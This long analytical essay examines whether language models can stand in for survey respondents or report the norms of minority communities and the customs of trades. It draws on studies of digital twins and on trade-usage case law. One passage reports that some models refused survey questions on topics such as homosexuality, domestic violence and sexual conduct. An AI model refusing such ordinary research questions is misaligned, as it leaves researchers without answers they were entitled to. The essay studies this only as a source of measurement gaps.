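The company later tested THESEUS, a system of digital twins, or simulated versions of respondents. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* puts the average error at 6.6 points for the whole population, 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. It also found that THESEUS pulled every group towards an even split, much like the flattening model. When two parties hold opposite views, pulling both towards the middle adds far less error to the overall result than to either party's.

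In September 2026, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center reported the opposite distortion in Smith and colleagues' *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, an experiment with digital twins. The simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults. According to one chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal. Pew also relies on real respondents for its work, though it is a non-profit with no product to protect.

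*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared samples simulated by three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, across groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. They tended to erase differences in what people reported about their own lives, such as access to services. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

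The direction of the error varies with the topic and the model, so researchers can't simply double the gap between groups, as they could if simulations always halved it. They need real data to know which way to correct, and with enough real data they have little need for the simulation.

Ratto's main result is also the most damaging for anyone who wants to learn about a particular community. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than the survey's overall average would have been, so their skill scores were below zero. Both models in the bookselling example do better than that, since their estimates are much closer to the independents' 80 percent than the trade's average of 52 percent is. To do worse than the average, a simulation has to get the differences between groups wrong, and the models in Ratto's study rarely reproduced which groups differed most. They were least accurate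 for ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work.

### More simulated people do not help

Pollsters can reduce the margin of error by interviewing more people. For the 60,360 simulated respondents in the Singapore study, the same formula gives a 95 percent margin of at most 0.4 points either way. But that number is meaningless as a measure of accuracy, because it only reflects how much the pooled answer would vary if the same model answered again, not how far the model's answers are from those of Singaporeans.

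When Verasight increased its simulated sample from 500 people to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. With 500 respondents, a percentage has a standard error from chance alone of about 2.2 points, and with 5,000 it has one of about 0.7. The larger sample therefore removed most of the random error, but random error was only a small part of the total error.

Better models and more detailed profiles have helped less than one might expect. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, compared simulated respondents with a nationally representative survey of 1,500 adults. The researchers switched to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and added each person's voting record and an indication of their attitudes. None of these changes reliably improved accuracy, and some of the additions reduced it.

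### Predicting individuals

If a model could predict each person's answer, its results for groups and for the whole sample would also be correct. *SocioBench* tests individual predictions with data from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks standard questions in more than 30 countries. Wang, Zhao and colleagues took 5,000 respondents and 555 questions on ten subjects, from religion to working life, and had models answer as each respondent. On average, the models matched the real person's answer 33 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for random guessing.

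The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, though in this study larger size and reasoning raised scores only slightly. The largest version of Qwen2.5 scored 37 percent and the smallest scored 33, although the largest has ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Letting a later Qwen model reason before it answered added less than one point.

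A score of 39 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how much people with the same profile disagree. If they split 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent between four answers to a question, a model that always gives the most popular answer is right 45 percent of the time. A model that picks answers at random in those proportions reproduces the community's distribution of answers, but it is right only 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 32.5 percent of the time.

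So we can't judge a silicon sample only by how accurately it predicts individuals' answers. Developers who tune a simulation to guess each person correctly may even push it towards giving everyone the popular answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues similarly found that where real answers clustered on a few options, the models' answers usually clustered more. Llama 3.3 did this most, while one of the Qwen models spread its answers too evenly.

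### Matching the answers but not the people

Kumagae and Kaneko used their distance measure to check whether simulated people resemble real ones. They ran six models on 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 election study. A second human sample would score about 1 on this measure, and higher scores are worse.

| | Values survey | Election study |
|---|---|---|
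| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| The same, plus the links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The models did worse than the generator that draws each answer separately, even though that generator can produce contradictory people, such as a devout atheist or a socialist who wants to abolish taxes. The comparison favors the two statistical generators, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same respondents they were scored against. Building such a generator also requires already having the survey data. Still, the comparison gives a sense of how far the simulated people are from real ones.

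The models went wrong in different ways. On the values survey, Llama 3.3's simulated people all stayed close to typical respondents, so the unusual respondents had no counterpart. On the election study, Qwen3.5 produced people whose combinations of answers were far from those of anyone in the sample. Adjusting the models' answers to match the real percentages on every question brought all six below the first generator, but none below the second. Using stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or more reasoning helped in some cases, but still brought none below the second generator.

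The Singapore study found something similar with a different method. Lam and colleagues made one map of opinions from the real survey and another from the simulated one. On each map, two answers are close together if the same respondents tend to give both. GPT-5.4 had estimated the average answers moderately well, but the two maps bore little resemblance to each other, and the simulated answers varied too little.

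The scrambling problem arises here too. A researcher who asks simulated booksellers what they do, what they think others do and what they think others expect is relying on the links between those answers. The models get those links wrong even when the percentages are about right.

### The same person, described in a different order

When a language model simulates a survey respondent, its answer can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the respondent's traits, because a word's effect can vary with its position. For example, "a Republican from Ohio, aged 45, Black, female" and "a Black woman from Ohio, aged 45, Republican" describe the same person but could produce different answers.

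In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had 18 models play respondents from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey that includes questions on policy. Changing only the order of the information, with the wording kept the same, could move the estimate of national opinion by ten percentage points or more. Few real changes in public opinion are that large, and a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points.

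Researchers can avoid some of this. Kumagae and Kaneko shuffled the questions and the order of the details for each simulated person, and varied the phrasing of the instructions and the profile, so that the result didn't depend on any single order. But the average over many orders isn't necessarily the true figure, so researchers should also report how much the results differed between orders. When comparing two communities, they should at least use the same order in both sets of profiles, so that a difference in layout isn't mistaken for a difference in norms.

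The order of the answers also matters. Shor and colleagues cite research in which models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". Shuffling the options removed that bias and left answers that were close to random. A researcher who saw only the pooled result might mistake it for evidence that the community was evenly divided.

Shor and colleagues also found that the models relied heavily on party on every issue, with much less sign that they used other parts of a profile accurately. In effect, the models were reporting what a typical Democrat or Republican is supposed to think. This works tolerably for Americans whose opinions follow their party, but less well for rarer groups such as Black Republicans. Nearly all the communities relevant to this question have customs unrelated to party, so the finding gives little reason for confidence that models can report their norms.

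### Asking for the group's answer outright

Suppose that 70 percent of independent booksellers approve of a practice, and that a model has learned this. It can give that figure when asked for it directly. But if it is asked to play 100 of these booksellers one at a time, it may infer each time that the bookseller probably approves, and answer yes. The simulated survey would then show 100 percent approval, even though the model had learned the correct figure.

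Varying the profiles helps only if the traits in them explain the disagreement. If 70 percent of booksellers approve in every age group, gender and city, a model that always gives the likelier answer for each simulated bookseller will report that all of them approve. This may partly explain why some answers in Pew's experiment looked nearly universal.

Jang and colleagues tried both approaches and found that models could describe distributions that they could not reproduce by sampling. Such comparisons seem to be rare, which is odd because asking a model directly for the distribution takes much less computation than sampling. Any study of simulated respondents could include the direct question as a baseline with very little extra computation.

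In Ratto's similar but harsher comparison, one number for everybody was more accurate than the simulated members of each group. But that number came from a real survey, so the result does not show that a model's direct estimate would have been more accurate too. When Eriksson and colleagues asked models directly about 90 societies, the adjustments for each society improved very little on the worldwide average, but they do not seem to have made the estimates worse. The two studies cover different groups and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

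A direct estimate can do some of what people want from a simulated population. To estimate opinion in the region where 80 percent of booksellers are independents, a researcher could ask the model for the percentage in each of the three groups and weight the answers by the region's mix. This takes three requests and lets someone who knows the trade see each group's figure and object to it. It can't show how one person's answers to different questions are related, but simulated people don't show that reliably either.

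### What simulated respondents are good for

The strongest argument for silicon sampling is its low price. Simulating every respondent 30 times in the Singapore exercise cost about $604 by the slow method and $302 by the fast one. Simulating each respondent once would have cost $10 to $20. A short survey of 1,000 real people can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and some of the people researchers most want to reach will not answer.

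The method is also fairly accurate on questions that pollsters ask often. Verasight found that THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. A good poll of real people could easily be off by as much. But on newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points.

That contrast may arise because a model is better at working out opinions on familiar subjects, or because its training data included the polls. Shor and colleagues raise the second possibility and say it is hard to rule out. For example, news reports give the president's approval rating every week, and a model can reproduce it without simulating any respondents.

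An election gives a cleaner test because nobody can have read the result in advance. Verasight reports in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* that simulated surveys for 14 Senate races in 2026 missed the gap between the two parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. (Both figures are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.) Real polls did better, but not overwhelmingly, and with only 14 races, luck could explain part of the difference. Still, each race came with months of polls and commentary, whereas the customs of a small trade come with neither, so they belong with the new and obscure questions rather than with presidential approval.

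Rankings are a more promising use than percentages. In one study listed in *synthetic respondents*, a table of research findings, simulated consumers ranked personal care products with 90 percent of the reliability that real consumers show when they take the same survey twice, although their ratings were too bunched together to use as absolute scores. For norms, the equivalent would be ranking practices within one community from most to least acceptable. Models also do that quite well when asked directly, mainly because most communities rank the obvious cases alike.

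The least risky use of simulated respondents is testing a questionnaire before real people see it, which Shor and colleagues list among the supporting roles for models. For example, if a survey asks booksellers whether they "return books early", some simulated booksellers might take "early" to mean before the contract allows, and others before the book has had a fair chance to sell. Some might answer with what they do, and others with what they think is proper. The researcher can use these misreadings to correct the question and then discard the answers, so it doesn't matter whether real booksellers would have given the same ones.

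## Minority communities: majority norms or stereotypes in place of actual practice

A model can misreport a minority's norms in two opposite ways, majority substitution and stereotyping. Suppose 80 percent of people in a town approve of serving wine at weddings, but only 30 percent of a small religious community there do. A model that puts the community's approval at 75 percent is substituting the town's norm. An estimate of zero is a stereotype that exaggerates both how much the community differs from the town and how much its members agree, since it leaves out those who approve.

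Someone planning a wedding who relied on the first answer would serve wine to guests who mostly disapprove of it, while relying on the second might lead them to tell a couple from the community that their own wedding has to be alcohol-free.

### How one model can make both errors

Models understated the differences between societies when Eriksson and colleagues asked them about 90 societies, but tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups when Pew Research Center had them simulate Americans. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Eriksson and colleagues named countries and asked for each group's average, while Pew had the model play individuals described by traits such as race and party. The studies also covered different subjects, and people write far more about some group differences than about others.

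A model that simulates individuals can make both errors if it always gives the likelier answer for each person, as in the example of the 100 booksellers. Differences between groups are exaggerated when their approval rates fall on opposite sides of 50 percent. If 45 percent of a minority and 55 percent of the majority approve of something, every simulated member of the minority disapproves and every simulated member of the majority approves, so a 10-point gap becomes 100 points. When both rates fall on the same side, the difference disappears. If the real figures are 60 and 80 percent, for example, everyone in both simulated groups approves.

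Real models are less rigid than this, but some come close. On each of 11 of the 19 questions about ethics, all the Singaporeans that GPT-5.4 simulated for Lam and colleagues gave answers in the same category, so the simulated Malays and Chinese could not differ on those questions.

The method of asking matters, but it does not determine the direction of the error. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared several ways of adding a country to 101 World Values Survey questions, including asking the model to play someone from the country and asking in the third person how people there would answer. Answers from GPT-5.4 and three other models often changed substantially, though not always towards people's real answers. Verasight's and Pew's digital twins of Americans also erred in opposite directions.

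Even with the same identity label, claims and method, one model can exaggerate the difference between two groups while another understates it. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had nine models play men and women and rate, on a six-point scale, how harmful various claims were to specific groups. On claims about abortion, three versions of GPT-3.5 gave ratings 2.1 to 3.4 points higher when playing women than when playing men, which is almost certainly far too large a gap. The gap was 0.07 points with GPT-4 and slightly reversed with GPT-5-mini.

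The researchers also included harmless statements such as "A circle is round", on which men and women should agree. GPT-3.5's simulated women rated these statements 0.4 to 0.7 points more harmful than its simulated men did. None of the nine models combined a clear gender gap on abortion with no clear gap on the harmless statements.

The third explanation, that models exaggerate the differences people write about most, has the best support. The evidence comes from differences that people have written a great deal about. Eriksson and colleagues' models tracked differences between societies best for kissing and flirting. In Shor and colleagues' draft on American policy opinions, 26 of 27 models exaggerated the distance between Democrats and Republicans on the draft's measure of polarisation, and most of them more than doubled it. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026)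 simulated 9,249 Americans who had reported in a 2012 survey which of 17 kinds of music they liked. Three models caricatured the differences by race and gender and reproduced outdated links between taste and class.

GPT-4 doesn't fit this explanation well, since few differences of opinion get more attention than those about abortion. Developers may have trained some models to play down differences between men and women, but Neumann and colleagues' results cannot show whether that happened. To test the explanation directly, researchers would first measure how often text mentions each difference, then ask models about the same groups in both ways. Until someone does this, a user should not assume that a model's picture of a minority errs in a known direction.

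### Which groups models describe worst

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, used the same Singapore survey as Lam and colleagues. They divided its respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, alone and in pairs, which gave 98 groups of at least 30 people. They told a model, for example, that it was a typical Singaporean who is Chinese and Buddhist, and it had to give that group's most common answer to each of 214 questions. On the 48 groups defined by two of age, ethnicity and religion, GPT-4.1 was right 57.4 percent of the time, and seven smaller open models averaged 45 percent.

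The open models' results for some of these groups were:

| Group | People surveyed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malay, aged 35–44 | 41 | 38.1% |
| Malay, aged 55–64 | 46 | 39.7% |
| Indian, aged 35–44 | 51 | 40.7% |
| Chinese, aged 45–54 | 298 | 43.1% |
| Malay Muslim | 227 | 44.0% |
| Chinese, aged 35–44 | 271 | 44.8% |
| Indian Muslim | 36 | 45.8% |
| Chinese, aged 16–24 | 113 | 48.9% |
| Chinese Protestant | 327 | 49.4% |

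Overall, the models were better at playing people who were young, male, Chinese or Christian, but belonging to the Chinese majority did not guarantee a better result. The models were worse at playing Chinese Singaporeans aged 45 to 54 than at playing Indian Muslims. Their scores for the best and worst Chinese age groups differed by 5.8 points, nearly as much as their scores for Malays and Chinese aged 35 to 44 (6.7 points).

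Part of the low score for Malays aged 35 to 44 may be survey noise. Suppose 40 percent of a group prefer one answer, 30 percent prefer another, and the rest are scattered. In a sample of 41 people, the second answer comes out on top roughly one time in five, and a model that gives the true favourite is then marked wrong. In a sample of 298, this happens about one time in 50. Tan and colleagues argue that noise is not the problem, because the top answer's lead over the next was no smaller in small groups than in large ones. But a ten-point lead among 41 people is much weaker evidence than the same lead among 298. Noise cannot explain the whole pattern, however, since the sample of Malay Muslims was fairly large and their score was still 5.4 points below that of Chinese Protestants.

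These scores also don't show which error the models made. On 49 of the 214 questions, all the groups had the same most common answer, so a model could get them right without information about any particular group. On the others, a wrong answer for Malays could be the Chinese majority's answer or an exaggerated idea of what Malays think. A tester could separate the two by checking how many wrong answers match the majority's.

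American studies also find large errors for minorities. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) reports that in Verasight's first comparison, the average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, but the error on disapproval of President Trump reached 15 points for Black respondents.

Giving the model a profile of the person it should answer as may do little about this. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, asked two small open models 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey, with and without a profile of up to eight traits. Without a profile, Qwen3-4B matched the answers of White respondents 40.3 percent of the time and those of Black respondents 35.2 percent of the time. With a profile, the figures were 40.7 and 36.8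 percent. Llama 2's accuracy barely changed for Black respondents and fell slightly for White ones. The profiles had the largest effects in the smallest groups, such as the four farm owners, where chance alone can change the score a lot. Both models mostly gave the same answers whichever profile they were given, though larger models might make better use of one.

Models can also describe large groups badly. In Shor and colleagues' draft, every model had a larger typical error for Republicans than for Democrats. Galarnyk and colleagues asked 11 models what share of people would agree with 400 everyday rules of conduct, without naming a group, and compared the answers with those of 100 Americans. Nine models came closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. Eight came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three, including GPT-4o, to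 those in the lowest income bracket. Each bracket contained few people, so these details are uncertain. Still, the "majority" in majority substitution may be whichever people a model's answers resemble, and an older person who asks about their own country can get a younger person's norm.

### Rare combinations

Simulated respondents would be most useful for groups that pollsters struggle to reach, and Black Republicans are the standard example. Shor and colleagues conclude that accuracy deteriorates substantially for such groups. Their table of results for these groups, which covers only GPT-3.5, partly supports this. Across 30 policy issues, the model's average error was no worse for the 121 Black Republicans in the survey (26.9 points) than for White Republicans (29.0 points). But it seems to have correctly identified the majority's position only half the time for Black Republicans, compared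 with 83 percent of the time for White Republicans.

Both results make sense if the model answered as a generic Republican. Suppose it reports 20 percent support for a policy that 45 percent of White Republicans and 55 percent of Black Republicans favour. Both errors are large, at 25 and 35 points, but the model gets the majority position wrong only for Black Republicans. Where Black Republicans are closer to an even split, errors of similar size can still lead to the wrong conclusion more often. A sample of 121 has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the true majority is uncertain on some issues.

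For someone who wants to know a group's norm, getting the direction wrong is usually worse than getting the percentage wrong. Testers should therefore report both kinds of error, especially for groups defined by several traits, where one trait (here, party) could hide the effect of another.

### Members' own words and outsiders' imitations

Wang and colleagues tested whether models reproduce an outsider's picture of a group. They recruited 3,200 participants and covered 16 American identities, including Black women, baby boomers, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Members of each group answered questions as themselves, while outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered each question 100 times "from the perspective of" the group.

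The researchers compared the texts in six ways, which made 24 comparisons per group across the four models. For the question of what it is like to be a member of the group in America today, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in:

- 23 of 24 comparisons for White people
- 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision
- 16 of 24 for non-binary people

If the models had been equally close to both, chance would have produced about one such result in 24. The six measures use the same answers, so the 23 results are not independent. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons for each group. The models were closer to outsiders in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase something positively,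 because the identity hardly changed anybody's answer.

Wang and colleagues suggest that White people, who come first on that list, seldom mention their race because they see it as the norm, so text that says "White person" often comes from somebody else. Text that names non-binary people or people with impaired vision also often comes from outsiders, because others discuss these groups a lot.

The models also portrayed groups as too uniform. For every model and question, their answers were less varied than those of actual group members on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of five possible positions in 100 answers. When playing non-binary people, the models repeatedly described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Real participants gave more complicated accounts, and one used both "he" and "they". Some outputs were caricatures. GPT-4 opened with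 "Hey girl!" or "Hey sis" when it played a Black woman and with "Hey buddy" when it played a White man.

These are old models, and the questions were about experiences and opinions, not norms. But the method would suit norms well. Members of a religious community could describe how they receive a guest, and outsiders could describe how they think members do it. Comparing the model's answer with both accounts would show which one it resembles more.

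### Where the errors come from

Models may misdescribe a group because they draw on what outsiders write about it rather than what its members write. The best evidence for this comes from Wang and colleagues, who replaced labels such as "Black man" in the prompt with names such as Darnell Pierre, since authors sign their texts with names more often than with descriptions of their race. The answers for Black men and women often moved towards those of real members, though not all the way, and not for Black men on Llama 2. White names helped less. This fits the idea that labels lead models to draw on writing about a group, while names lead them to draw on writing by its members. Using names can't help people whose identity isn't revealed by a name, including two of the groups that the models described worst.

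Models may misreport a community's norms partly because its members write little. Wang and colleagues point out that 37 percent of the world's population has never used the internet and that some cultures pass on their customs by speech. Text from outsiders cannot fully replace accounts that nobody has written down. However, a shortage of text cannot be the only cause, because models also do badly on White Americans and Republicans, who write plenty. Ma and colleagues found that a bias towards Western, educated and well-off people, which is the usual suspected cause, did not explain models' errors for individuals well, at least for musical taste within the United States.

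Developers train models to avoid giving offence, so a model may soften its answers about a group or decline to answer. Refusals are uncommon. In Tan and colleagues' study, a few models refused questions on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, but none refused more than 6.7 percent of all questions. Galarnyk and colleagues saw refusals mainly on sexual conduct and mental health. Even a few refusals can matter if they concern the norms that distinguish a community from others.

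Softening is harder to measure. One model that Wang and colleagues tested, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on examples with the moralising removed, and its answers were still less varied than people's. So a model can make a group look uniform without being trained to be cautious, though the two GPT models, which had more of that training, gave especially uniform answers.

For the 90 societies, asking in the local language helped only modestly. In a test by Tan and colleagues, the three models built for Southeast Asia scored slightly lower on average than the four general ones. One of the three, SEA-LION, was right 53 percent of the time before any extra training, more than any other open model in the test, and Tan and colleagues think this shows that models built for a region do better. But the other two scored 44 and 36 percent. The researchers gave their instructions in English, so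 the test provides little evidence of how well the models would answer a Malay speaker asking in Malay.

A survey of a few dozen members can make a model's correct answer look wrong, as the calculation for the Malay group shows, and it can also hide a real error. Malays make up about 12 percent of the Singapore sample, so an error of 20 points for them moves the national average by only 2.4 points, and a developer who checks only that average may never notice the problem.

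Extra training can raise average accuracy without reducing the inequality between groups. Tan and colleagues trained the seven open models on the answers of 50 groups, then tested them on the 48 combinations the models had not seen. Accuracy rose from 45 to 62 percent. Among the groups defined by age and ethnicity, Malays aged 55 to 64 started second from the bottom and finished last, gaining 15.5 points against an average of 18.5. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened on a measure that counts how far off each answer was.

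### Tests that members can write themselves

Community members are best placed to spot these errors, and they can find the worst ones without running a survey. Neumann and colleagues designed their test for people who know a subject well but cannot collect a large sample. A community can adapt it by writing two sets of questions. One set would cover practices that members know differ from their neighbours', to catch answers that substitute majority norms. The other would cover practices they know they share with their neighbours, to catch stereotyping like GPT-3.5's on the harmless statements.

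Another check requires no correct answers at all. If a model says that 30 percent of a community and 80 percent of everyone else approve of wine at weddings, its figure for the whole town has to lie between the two. In symbols,

*town* = *q* × *community* + (1 − *q*) × *everyone else*

where *q* is the community's share of the population. If the community makes up a tenth of the town, the answer should be 75 percent. A reply of 85 percent is impossible whatever the community's size.

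Neumann and colleagues applied this test to men, women and the average person on four divisive topics. They required the average person's rating to fall between the two groups' ratings on at least 80 percent of the claims, and only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and wording met that standard. The test is strict when a model gives both groups nearly the same rating, because a small variation then puts the average outside their range. On illegal immigration, the value of *q* showed that Llama 3's ratings for the "average" person were consistent only with a population that was at least 95 percent male. A minority community could use the same test to check whether a model's ratings for "people in this country" take its members into account.

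A model can pass the check and still be inaccurate. If it copies the majority's figure and gives 80 percent for the community, the neighbours and the town, its answers are consistent, so members still need their own questions.

Community members also need to judge the answers themselves. Tan and colleagues had three people who were Singaporean or had lived there for at least five years compare the models' written replies, then checked how closely an AI judge agreed with them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.63 on whether a reply expressed the right value, but only 0.32 on whether it sounded authentic. An AI judge might therefore approve a reply that a member would recognise as an outsider's. Residents of a country are not necessarily good judges of every group in it, so a test of Malay norms should have Malay judges.

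### Is the label too coarse to have a norm?

Some would object that neither Malays nor non-binary people have a single norm, because members disagree and also differ in age, job, neighbourhood and religion. On this view, any answer a model gives about the group's norm rests on a false premise, and a more accurate model would only be better at stereotyping.

Tan and colleagues' method scores only a group's most common answer. They admit this may silence minorities within the group, and they warn against reading the result as a description of any individual. Their data show how a broad label can mislead. Asked how worried they were about a war involving Singapore, women over 35 most often said "very much", while women under 35 most often said "not much", as did men. A report that women there worry more about war would miss this difference between age groups.

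The same data show that labels are informative for some questions, even if they are too coarse for others. Groups differed most on religious values and least on trust and social ties. A model asked about Malay Singaporeans can reasonably distinguish them from their neighbours on religious values, but should be cautious about doing so on trust and social ties.

The objection is also weaker for norms than for opinions. Members can disagree about whether a rule is good and still know that others expect them to follow it. A researcher can use Romney and colleagues' method to check whether members share that knowledge. If their answers show that they don't, the accurate report is that the group has no single norm on the matter, perhaps with a note on which families, congregations or generations have one.

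A user should name the narrowest community that fits the situation, such as a particular congregation instead of a religion, and ask how much its members differ. But the model will probably have less text about a narrower community, and there will be fewer people to survey to check its answers.

### When people act on a wrong report

Outsiders have long spoken for minorities, and the results suggest what a model could do on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues describe how relatives and carers spoke on behalf of autistic people and pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own wishes for accommodation and less stigma were neglected. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people to learn what blindness is like, although someone who has just been blindfolded doesn't move through the world as a blind person does. In both cases, people found the substitute's account plausible enough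 to rely on.

Reports about norms can also change what people do. In an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, a true figure about norms affected which jobs Saudi women chose. A false figure from a model could presumably push people the other way, and a young person who asks what their own community would think of them has particular reason to believe it.

Substituting majority norms mostly hurts people whose practices differ from the majority's. If a hospital asks a model how families in a minority community expect to hear bad news, and the model gives the general custom, the hospital will treat them like everyone else and may never learn that it offended them. Stereotyping hurts members of the community who don't fit the stereotype. A manager who reads that people of some faith avoid office parties may stop inviting a colleague who would have come.

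Organisations can build either error into a procedure. Neumann and colleagues chose their task because fact-checkers have to decide which false claims to look into first, partly based on how much harm a claim could do to a particular group. If a team used GPT-3.5 to simulate women's ratings, claims about abortion would get higher priority. If it switched to GPT-4, simulated women would rank those claims much as simulated men do, a change that would have nothing to do with women's actual views.

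## Commercial custom and contract terms

A wrong account of a business custom can cost somebody money, because a court may hold a company to a practice that its contract never mentions. The standard example is *Smith v Wilson*, an English case of 1832 about the lease of a rabbit warren. The lease set a price per thousand rabbits, and the court allowed evidence that in that part of the country a "thousand" rabbits meant 1,200. A newcomer who relied on the dictionary meaning would have expected payment for every 1,000 rabbits, and a language model that relied on it would make the same mistake.

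### What a party has to prove

American states have enacted versions of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other commercial dealings. Under section 1-303, a practice needs "regularity of observance in a place, vocation, or trade" to count as a usage (New York State Senate, *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, 2014). The existence and scope of a usage are questions of fact, so a party who relies on one has to bring evidence. That party also has to notify the other side beforehand. If a trade has written the usage down in a code, the judge decides what the code means. Usages apply to companies that work in the trade and to others that know or should know about them.

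A trade usage doesn't have to be old or universal. Under an official comment on an earlier version of the section, in Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, new usages qualify, as do those that "the great majority of decent dealers" currently observe. But when the sources of a contract's meaning can't reasonably be reconciled, the written terms come first, then the way the parties have carried out this contract, then their earlier dealings with each other, and finally trade custom. So even a perfect report of the custom may not tell a company what its own contract requires.

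For many sales between companies in different countries, the equivalent rule is Article 9 of the UN sales convention. It binds the parties to usages they have agreed to and practices they have established between themselves. Unless they agree otherwise, it also binds them to a usage they knew or ought to have known, if it is widely known and regularly followed in international dealings in that trade. According to a case digest by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2016), the party who alleges a usage generally has to prove that it meets these conditions.

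Some attempts to prove a trade usage succeed and others fail. One supreme court accepted that dealers usually sell used construction vehicles without a guarantee, but a buyer in another case could not prove a usage that silence after a letter of confirmation counts as consent. Some rulings are hard to take seriously as findings of custom, such as one in which an arbitral tribunal relied on trade usages to hold that an organisation's average profit margin is 10 percent in any line of business.

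Even a quite local trade usage can bind a foreigner. Niederberger's *Case 425* summarises a dispute between a German wood seller and an Austrian buyer in which the courts applied the "Tegernseer Gebräuche", a set of regional timber usages. Under the Austrian Supreme Court's 2000 decision, which CISG-online publishes in English, a usage is widely known if most people doing business in the field recognise it. The people who ought to know it are those based in the area and those who have continuously done business there for a considerable time.

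English law recognizes a trade custom only if people in the trade regularly observe the practice and regard it as binding. Praštalo, in *Reimagining usages of international trade in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)*, quotes a judge who distinguished what merchants habitually do "as a matter of grace" from what the other side has a right to demand. This is close to the difference between a descriptive norm and an injunctive one. Anyone who asks a model about a trade's custom should therefore ask what firms usually do and, separately, whether a firm could insist on it.

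### A custom confined to one island

*Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981), a US federal appeals court decision, shows how small the relevant community can be. Nanakuli, a paving contractor on Oahu, Hawaii, bought all its asphalt from Shell. The contract set the price as "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". In January 1974, Shell raised that price from $44 to $76 a ton and applied the increase to asphalt Nanakuli needed for jobs it had bid on at the old price.

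Nanakuli claimed that suppliers to Oahu's paving trade always gave "price protection", meaning that they held the old price for work a paver had already bid on. The custom made sense because most large jobs were for government agencies, which refused to let contractors pass on increases in the cost of materials. A paver without price protection could therefore lose a great deal of money.

The evidence that suppliers customarily protected prices was unusually good. Managers from two companies that sold crushed rock to the pavers testified that they had routinely protected prices since the early 1960s or before. An affidavit from Chevron, the only other asphalt supplier on the islands, described the same practice. Shell itself had held its price for Nanakuli after increases in 1970 and 1971.

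Shell argued that the relevant trade was the sale of asphalt, which would have excluded the evidence from the rock suppliers. The court accepted the broader definition, "the asphaltic paving trade in Hawaii", because the market was so small and Shell's local representative knew it so well. It also held that a jury could reasonably treat price protection as an exception to the posted price instead of a contradiction of it. The court reinstated the jury's award of $220,800.

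A model that read only Shell's contract would probably have predicted that Nanakuli had to pay the posted price. Reading Nanakuli's other supply contracts would not have helped much, since none of the rock suppliers had promised price protection in writing. A manager at one supplier testified that the suppliers took the pavers' word for which jobs they had bid on. The custom was well established, but most of the evidence for it was in people's memories and in the prices they had charged.

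### Doubts about whether usages exist

Lisa Bernstein, an American legal scholar, doubts that many trades have uniform usages at all. As Praštalo recounts, she studied committees' attempts to write down the customs of the hay, grain and feed, textile and silk trades. Committee members disagreed even about common terms, though their job would have been easy if clear customs had existed. She gives a similar example from the lumber trade, where people knew that a "2×4" was not exactly two inches by four but long disagreed about its actual size. The term had "one meaning in the West and one in the South", and its meaning also differed between wet and dry wood.

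Praštalo replies that this shows there were several usages, each shared by a smaller group. That seems right for the 2×4, and it fits Oahu's pavers too. But it does not help someone who asks a model what the term means "in the lumber trade", because that question has no single answer. A good reply would be to ask which region and kind of wood the user means.

Bernstein also found that courts rarely see good evidence of usages, such as statistics on what firms in a trade actually do. Djakhongir Saidov argues that judges and arbitrators have accepted usages on flimsy proof and in effect created them. He calls these "phantom usages". According to Praštalo, part of the problem is that contracts and records of transactions are almost never public, and a proper study of a trade would usually cost more than the dispute justifies, while witnesses are cheaper. Published judgments are therefore an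 unreliable source for a model. If a court wrongly finds that a custom exists, and textbooks repeat the finding, the model may learn it as a fact about the trade.

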